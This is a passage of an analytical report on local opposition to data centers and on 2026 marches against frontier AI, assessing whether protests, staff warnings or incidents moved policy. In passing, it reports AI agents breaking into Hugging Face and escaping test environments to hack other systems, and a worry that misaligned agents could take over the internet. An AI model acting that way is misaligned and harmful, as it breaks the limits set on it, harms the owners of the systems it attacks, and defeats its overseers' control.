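Many data centers are late for reasons unrelated to protest. In several metropolitan areas a new grid connection takes seven to ten years, and manufacturers quote three to five years for one component of large transformers. Knuhtsen and colleagues describe a campus in New Jersey whose first 50 megawatts took ten or eleven months to build instead of the promised four, because suppliers delivered late and installation took longer than expected. Bad weather and a change in chip design were among the causes of delay at a site in Denton, Texas.

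When two obstacles delay a project at the same time, only the longer one may affect when it is finished. If a developer must wait three years for a transformer, a one-year moratorium on building permits during that wait adds no delay, provided the developer can keep its place in the queue. Attributing every project delay in a county with a moratorium to local opposition would therefore exaggerate the effect of protest.

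The two obstacles can also make each other worse. Developers who can't get power from the grid often build their own gas plants, which need air permits and sometimes pipelines, and opponents can challenge each additional permit. This happened to Project Jupiter. According to Currence, projects that would generate some or all of their own power make up fewer than a tenth of announced facilities but nearly half of announced capacity, so the largest sites are the most exposed to these challenges.

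### Who absorbs the delays

Northeastern University quotes Aldrich, one of its professors, as saying, "Developers facing organized resistance don't stop building: They relocate." According to Knuhtsen and colleagues, a large company buys land in several places, withdraws from a hostile county before a formal vote can set an example for others, and applies in a friendlier one. Gutierrez's categories don't include relocation, so they don't distinguish a project that moves to another county from one that is abandoned.

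There is less evidence that protests drive projects abroad. Data Center Watch has begun to track similar campaigns in Europe, Australia and South Africa, where residents also object to data centers' demand for power and water. A developer who leaves the United States may therefore face the same opposition.

Large companies can withstand delays better than small ones. They have lawyers and long relationships with utilities and local officials, and they can pay in advance to reserve scarce equipment, which pushes buyers with less money down the queue. The gap between the two forecast revisions, 1 percent for the largest cloud companies and up to 5 percent for other builders, fits this pattern. Local opposition could explain the gap, but so could inexperience. In the entry model, opposition raises fixed costs and so favors concentration.

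Local opposition to data centers could favor Google over the other two frontier developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, because Google builds many of its own data centers while they depend more on sites that others build. The effect has not been large enough to remove any of the three from the frontier.

Many data center developers hide their customers, so the number of blocked projects that would have served frontier AI developers is unknown. In Gutierrez's seven detailed cases, only two projects had a named technology company behind them, Google and Amazon. The share that would have served frontier developers is probably small, since most blocked projects were at an early stage and many had no customer.

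There is therefore no sign yet that local opposition has changed who holds frontier capabilities. If it does, the most likely result is fewer American competitors at the frontier, though a severe slowdown across the United States would also help Chinese developers catch up.

### A patchwork of local rules

Local victories have made American siting rules less uniform. Harpersville, Alabama, adopted a six-month moratorium in August 2026, although it had received no proposal. Santa Fe County, New Mexico, adopted an 18-month moratorium, and Independence County, Arkansas, stopped new data centers until 2031. Aton describes a "kaleidoscope of new rules" that adds time and cost to projects and leaves companies with hundreds of local governments to lobby.

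Some places copy one another. In November four Ohio cities banned data centers that use more than 25 megawatts, and three Maine communities approved six-month moratoria. State rules can also replace local ones, as New York's may do once its moratorium ends. A Texas law already makes large electricity users prove they control their site, pay at least $100,000 for a study and agree to reduce their use when the grid is short of power. The law has discouraged speculative applications without a ban.

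A single national rule on data centers looks unlikely for now. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez want to ban new data centers, according to Bisnow's *'Playing Catch-Up'*. But only 16 percent of the congressional winners Data Center Watch tracked in November supported a ban or moratorium at any level of government. Trump would almost certainly veto a federal ban, and overriding the veto would take two-thirds of both houses of Congress.

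The federal government has not overridden local rules either. Trump's July 2025 executive order on data centers sped up federal permits and offered federal land, but left zoning to states and local governments. A December 2025 order called for a proposal to override state AI laws, but exempted state laws on data center infrastructure, apart from general permitting reforms.

Developers can sometimes overcome local opposition by suing. In September 2025 Saline Township, Michigan, refused to rezone farmland for a large data center. The developer, Related Digital, sued, claiming the township was unlawfully excluding a legitimate use of land. The township settled within weeks and allowed the project, which became part of Stargate. Vila expects more of these disputes to go to court. A small township that can't afford a long lawsuit may settle even if it would have won, so lawsuits could weaken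 many of the local restrictions that opponents have secured.

None of this has made AI governance more coherent in CFR's sense. Siting rules determine where a company may build and how much power and water it may use, but not what models it may train there or what tests those models must pass before release. A nationwide moratorium on new data centers would limit the compute available in the United States, but American developers could still train any model their existing data centers could handle. People who want rules for the models themselves have had to campaign for them separately.

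## Marches and campaigns to halt advanced AI

Campaigners for limits on frontier models drew a few people to their first pickets in 2023 and hundreds to marches in London and San Francisco in 2026. In the second half of 2026, the White House and the heads of the leading AI companies moved somewhat closer to the campaigners' position. The order of events suggests that misbehaving AI agents and warnings from company staff contributed more to this shift than the marches did.

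### The groups and their demands

PauseAI, founded in the Netherlands in 2023, wants an international treaty that stops the training of the most powerful general AI systems until developers can show the systems are safe. It keeps its protests legal and asks supporters to write to politicians. Stop AI, based in the San Francisco area, wants a permanent worldwide ban on AI more capable than people. Its members have blocked the entrance to OpenAI's offices, and police have arrested several of them.

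A third group, Stop the AI Race, has a narrower demand. According to *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race* (Sloan, 2026), it wants every major lab's chief executive to commit publicly to pausing frontier development if every other major lab in the world credibly does the same. Sloan joined the group's July march because of that demand and would have skipped a march about AI being bad in general.

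A conditional promise doesn't require a company to do anything until all its rivals have made the same one, so a chief executive can agree without putting the company at a disadvantage. For the same reason, one refusal is enough to prevent the pause. If eight developers each had an 80 percent chance of agreeing and decided independently, there would be only a 17 percent chance that all eight agreed (0.8⁸). Each promise would probably make the next one easier, which would improve the odds. But companies can't commit "credibly" unless someone can check what Chinese and American companies are training, and no government can yet do that reliably.

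Other groups object to AI's present effects as much as to its future dangers. Pull The Plug, a British group, objects to misinformation, surveillance, copyright theft and environmental damage, and wants more democratic control over AI. In the United States, climate activists, civil rights leaders and national labor unions launched Irreplaceable in August 2026, according to KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026). The group describes its aims as "a say", "a stake" and "a slowdown", the last meaning preventing AI systems that threaten human existence.

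### How big the marches were

PauseAI's first picket, outside Microsoft's Brussels office in May 2023, drew a handful of people. A year later the group held protests in several countries before the AI summit in Seoul, and about 20 people came to the one in London. In June 2025 about 60 people protested outside Google DeepMind's London office.

The marches of 2026 were several times larger. In February more than 300 people walked from OpenAI's London office to those of Google and Meta, according to *Rreziku i zhdukjes njerëzore*, by the Turkish news agency Anadolu. Campbell (2026) reported "dozens" of people outside Anthropic's headquarters at the San Francisco march on March 21 in *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI*, while the event page of the organisers, Stop The AI Race, lists 189 attendees. The crowd may have grown on its way to OpenAI and xAI, or some people who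 registered may not have come. On July 11 hundreds marched in San Francisco from OpenAI's headquarters to the offices of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, Hunter (2026) reported from the scene in *Photos*.

PauseAI's march in London on November 21 was probably the largest so far, but its size is uncertain. Anadolu reported the next day, in *İngiltere'de yüzlerce eylemci yapay zekaya yönelik daha sert düzenlemeler istedi*, that hundreds of people had walked from the BBC's headquarters to Downing Street. Mills (2026) gives a higher figure of around 1,000 in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*, published two weeks later on a small AI news site, but doesn't explain who counted. "Hundreds" is the safer description, and 1,000 is best treated as an upper limit.

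On December 5, hundreds more people took the same route in a march organised by Pull The Plug and the climate group Extinction Rebellion, whose demands included limits on data centers. The groups behind the two London marches held them separately, two weeks apart.

Attendance was much lower at some other events. About two dozen people rallied outside a software conference in San Francisco on September 17, a week after an Anthropic researcher put the chance of human extinction above 10 percent (Torrez 2026, *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*). Irreplaceable's national walkout on October 20 reached 50 cities and college campuses, but KQED saw only about two dozen people at OpenAI's office. If every site had drawn that many, the national total would have been about 1,200.

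None of these protests was large-scale by the standards of earlier movements. Even if 1,000 people marched in London, the Nuclear Freeze march of 1982 was about a thousand times larger. Those 1,000 people would be about 0.0015 percent of the British population, whereas the Tea Party rallies of 2009 drew roughly 0.15 to 0.25 percent of Americans, at least a hundred times the share. Even the occupation of the reactor site at Wyhl drew several thousand people. The large-scale protests CFR asks about therefore haven't happened yet, at least as marches.

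A movement can succeed without large crowds. The European campaign against GM food relied instead on supermarkets that feared losing customers. Campaigners against frontier AI have not yet found a similar source of pressure.

### What the public already thinks

Most Americans already agree with the mildest version of the campaigners' case. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80 percent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development, and 9 percent preferred to develop AI as fast as possible. In a poll that autumn for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a pause, 64 percent thought developers should not build superhuman AI until it is proven safe, or should never build it. In October 2026 the polling center AP-NORC reported that most US adults thought AI was developing too fast.

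Such answers are easy to give because the questions leave out most of the drawbacks of slowing AI. Someone who says AI is moving too fast may not be willing to pay more for cloud services, wait longer for a new medicine or see a Chinese company take the lead. Support for a complete halt is probably well below 80 percent.

Still, campaigners who want regulation don't need to change many minds. They have a different problem, which is that few people vote on the issue. Political scientists call the importance that voters attach to an issue its salience. For a candidate who promises to slow AI down:

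net votes gained = (supporters × share who would switch) − (opponents × share who would switch)

Suppose 70 percent of voters want AI slowed, but only 1 percent of them would change their vote over it. Another 10 percent want AI to speed up, and 5 percent of them would change their vote, perhaps because they work in the industry. A candidate who supports slowing AI gains 0.7 percent of the electorate and loses 0.5 percent. That net gain of 0.2 points is hardly worth a fight with rich companies. Persuading another tenth of the electorate that AI should slow down raises the net gain only to 0.3 points. But if 3 percent of the original supporters would change their vote, it rises to 1.6 points, enough to matter in a close race.

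There is some evidence that protests can make an issue matter more to voters. Omar Wasow found that nonviolent protests during the American civil rights era increased press coverage of civil rights and the share of people who considered it the country's most important problem. Those protests were far larger and more frequent than any against AI, and violence against the protesters drew much of the coverage. A serious AI incident can also make the issue matter more to voters, without any protests.

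### The events of 2026 in order

The table lists the year's main protests alongside incidents, warnings and decisions that might explain the same changes in policy.

| Date | Event | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| January | Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind says he is open to a conditional pause | Company statement |
| February | March in London | Protest |
| March 21 | March in San Francisco | Protest |
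| July 11 | March in San Francisco | Protest |
| July | OpenAI's agents break into the AI platform Hugging Face | Incident |
| August 2 | The European Commission gains powers to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models | Government decision |
| September 3 | Senator Bernie Sanders promotes a bill to pause advanced AI | Proposed law |
| September 8 | Jacob Coxon's public accusations and Evan Hubinger's extinction warning | Staff warnings |
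| September 12 | Dario Amodei of Anthropic calls for a slowdown | Company statement |
| September 14 | President Trump calls fears that AI will destroy humanity a "hoax" | Government statement |
| Mid-September | Small protests in London and San Francisco | Protest |
| September 29 | Six companies sign the White House accord | Voluntary agreement |
| October 4 | Trump announces an AI task force | Government decision |
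| October 20 | National walkout | Protest |
| November 3 | US midterm elections | Election |
| November 16 | California sues OpenAI over the July break-in | Lawsuit |
| November 19 | Trump tells foreign leaders he opposes "any form of robust regulation" | Government statement |
| November 21 | March in London | Protest |
| December 4 | Bloomberg reports that the Commission plans to investigate Anthropic and OpenAI | Enforcement |
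| December 5 | March in London | Protest |

The biggest changes came in September, more than two months after the last sizable march and about two months after the July break-in, but within three weeks of the staff warnings.

The protests were partly a response to the same incidents and warnings. IBTimes UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026) describes campaigners who gathered outside Downing Street after the warning by Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that stress-tests methods for keeping AI under control. Anadolu reports that the November march followed a series of incidents and warnings from industry insiders.

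### The White House accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX made voluntary safety commitments in the September 29 accord. The White House later told them to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).

No clear evidence connects the accord with the marches, and its content suggests a different source. PauseAI and Stop the AI Race want a pause, which the accord does not require. Its use of outside auditors is much closer to the first step of a plan that Anthropic's chief executive had published 17 days earlier. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed that every frontier company give independent evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's, and committed Anthropic to doing so at once. The companies also had an interest in voluntary commitments,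 which are easier for them to accept than a law.

Trump's position moved back and forth. Two weeks after calling the fears a hoax, he signed the accord with the companies. Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026) reports that in early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. By November 19, with the midterms over, he was speaking against robust regulation again. That pattern would fit a president worried about voters before an election, and protest is supposed to work by creating that worry. But it would equally fit a president responding to polls, to the July break-in or to the companies.

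### States against the federal government

Opponents of the AI industry won their clearest victory in Congress before the marches grew. Republican leaders had sought a ten-year ban on states enforcing their own AI laws. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove the ban from a budget bill, after state attorneys general, Republican governors, child safety groups and musicians had lobbied against it.

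Trump then tried to curb state AI laws by executive order. In December 2025 he told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court, and he threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose laws he considered burdensome. New York's governor signed a frontier AI safety law later that month anyway. Campbell reports that the White House was still pushing a national framework on the weekend of the March protest in San Francisco.

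States have also used existing laws. California's lawsuit alleges that OpenAI's safeguards were inadequate and that the July attack was foreseeable, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI* (2026). The attack gave the state grounds to sue without any protest.

A federal override would make American rules more uniform, and perhaps weaker. Campaigners who defend state laws are therefore keeping the rules fragmented for now, in the hope of a stricter national law later. Irreplaceable wants such a law. The bill closest to the marchers' demands, from Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would ban artificial superintelligence and pause advanced AI development. It will lapse in January 2027, when the current Congress ends, unless both houses pass it first.

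### Enforcement in Europe

The EU began enforcing its rules on general-purpose AI models on August 2, 2026, a date the AI Act had set two years earlier, so that year's marches can't have determined the timing. Since then the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine their developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, 2026).

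The planned investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI concern agents that escaped test environments and hacked other systems, incidents both companies had disclosed. Protest might have affected how willing the Commission was to use its new powers, but the disclosures gave it a strong reason to act even without public pressure. If it fines an American company, Europe's rules will have more force, but Europe and the United States may end up further apart.

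### Changes at the companies

Organisers' best claim to have influenced a frontier company involves Google DeepMind. In September 2025 Michael Trazzi, later an organiser of Stop the AI Race, went on hunger strike outside its London office. The main demand was that DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, commit to a conditional pause. Four months later, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, Hassabis said he would be open to one. Stop the AI Race presents this on its event page as meeting the demand.

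The order of events is consistent with the protest having influenced Hassabis, but he had talked for years about researchers cooperating internationally as AI approached human ability. He may have been giving an existing opinion when asked, though the protest could have made the question more likely. He expressed openness to a pause but did not commit to one, and Google continued training new models.

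PauseAI also had a modest success with British politicians. At the June 2025 protest outside Google DeepMind, 60 protesters accused the company of breaking the Seoul safety commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro before publishing a full safety report. Google had published its report by the time of the protest, but that August about 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter from PauseAI making the same complaint. The protesters had helped to get the legislators' attention, which is a good result for a small group.

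Amodei's September 2026 call for a slowdown was a much bigger change, but neither of the two reasons he gives for it involves protesters. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the Hugging Face break-in had shown what a large group of misaligned agents might do. He worries that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over the entire internet. The call came only days after Coxon's resignation, as the New York Times noted in a report quoted by Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls For AI Slowdown* (2026).

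People don't always know or admit what changed their minds, and chief executives have reasons not to credit the people who picket them. But Amodei also writes that a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behavior. Today's models are different, he says, so an extra year or two would be useful. On that account, he changed his mind because the models improved, not because of PauseAI's years of protest.

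Amodei's plan also stops short of what the marchers want. He says pacing "does not mean halting model training", and he wants to keep the American lead. If the plan worked, democratic countries would have more coherent rules, and the same few companies would stay at the frontier.

### The case against marching

Some critics of AI think opposition of this kind can't work. The programmer Cecile (2026), in *AI sucks. Hating it is not enough*, expects AI to do terrible harm but argues that people can't uninvent it or boycott it out of existence and can barely regulate it. Cecile accepts that these efforts might help a little but wants opponents to focus on shaping a world that has AI in it. The argument is stronger against a ban on AI than against a limit on the largest training runs, because only a few companies can carry those out.

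Small marches may also wrongly suggest that hardly anyone cares. One outside OpenAI drew two dozen people the month after the company's own chief executive had warned of losing control to AI. Lohmann's model implies that a careful politician should learn little from a crowd of committed activists, but a less careful one may conclude that the issue is safe to ignore.

The fear of looking fringe is greatest when protesters break the law. In November 2025, OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after an alleged threat from someone who had been involved with Stop AI. Stop AI said it had already cut ties with that person and remained nonviolent. Experiments on other movements suggest that radical tactics can help a movement's more moderate groups, but most people have never heard of PauseAI, the more moderate group here, and may not distinguish it from Stop AI.

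Marches could also turn a broadly shared opinion into a partisan one. The 22 partners listed in Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* include the Sunrise Movement, the Women's March and National Nurses United, but no well-known conservative or religious organization. If Republican voters come to see a slowdown as a Democratic cause, some of the 80 percent who favor safety rules could change their minds. Partisanship has a benefit too, because a party that adopts a cause can pass laws when it wins. But ratifying a treaty almost always requires votes from both parties.

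Protests also risk handing the lead to less careful developers. Marchers can put pressure on Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, whose offices are in cities where protest is legal, but not on Moonshot in Beijing. If the three leaders stopped and Moonshot kept its pace, Moonshot would reach their current level in about three months. Stop the AI Race worded its demand to avoid this, and PauseAI wants a treaty for the same reason. But neither group controls how companies respond, and the company that cares most about its reputation for safety may be the first to slow down. Anthropic's promise to admit outside evaluators creates little such risk because it hardly delays training.

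Campaigners disagree about whether company leaders are allies. When the chief executives called for restraint, the digital rights group Fight for the Future responded with *don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously*. Its director, Evan Greer, argued that the industry can't regulate itself and that strict regulation should cover harm AI has already done as well as future dangers. A group focused on extinction can work with Amodei more easily than one that also holds companies like his responsible for surveillance.

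### The case for building slowly

Organisers reply that every large movement was once small. In *Freeze AI!*, Lovely (2026) recommends copying the Nuclear Freeze, which began in 1980 with ballot questions in three state Senate districts in western Massachusetts. The proposal won 59 percent of the vote in those districts, which Reagan carried the same year. Within two years, about a million people marched in New York. Lovely attributes this to a demand that anyone could understand and to a coalition that included Catholic bishops, labor unions, retired admirals and people who wanted a balanced budget.

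The Nuclear Freeze is an encouraging precedent, but people remember it because it grew, and most small movements don't. It spread by winning local votes before it filled Central Park. The campaign to halt frontier AI has not followed that route so far, though the campaign against data centers is doing so. A city can ban a data center, while a local vote on training runs would be symbolic. The Freeze votes were also symbolic, but politicians saw from them how widely people shared the concern.

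Irreplaceable is trying to join the two campaigns. Its *Our Plan* starts from anger about data centers, electricity bills, layoffs and children's safety. It aims to build a base in 2026 and a coalition in 2027, make AI an issue "nobody can dodge" in the 2028 elections, and push a new president and Congress to act in their first hundred days. Its target is to have binding rules in place by January 1, 2030. At the October rally outside OpenAI, some signs were about water and data centers, although the official demand was a freeze on AI development.

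This breadth could attract far more people than fear of extinction alone. It could also obscure the demand that drew Sloan to the July march and let politicians satisfy most of the coalition with cheaper electricity and rules for children's apps while frontier training continues.

Timing is a harder problem for people mainly concerned about catastrophe. If frontier training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, it will be about 140 times today's level by the start of 2030. Chris, a 33-year-old at the November march in London who gave only his first name, told Anadolu that AI might pass human level within a year or two and called for an immediate moratorium. If he is right about the timing, rules introduced in 2030 will come too late, and campaigners would do better to prepare a treaty or bill that governments could adopt soon after the next serious incident. If progress is slower, there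 is time for patient organising to work.
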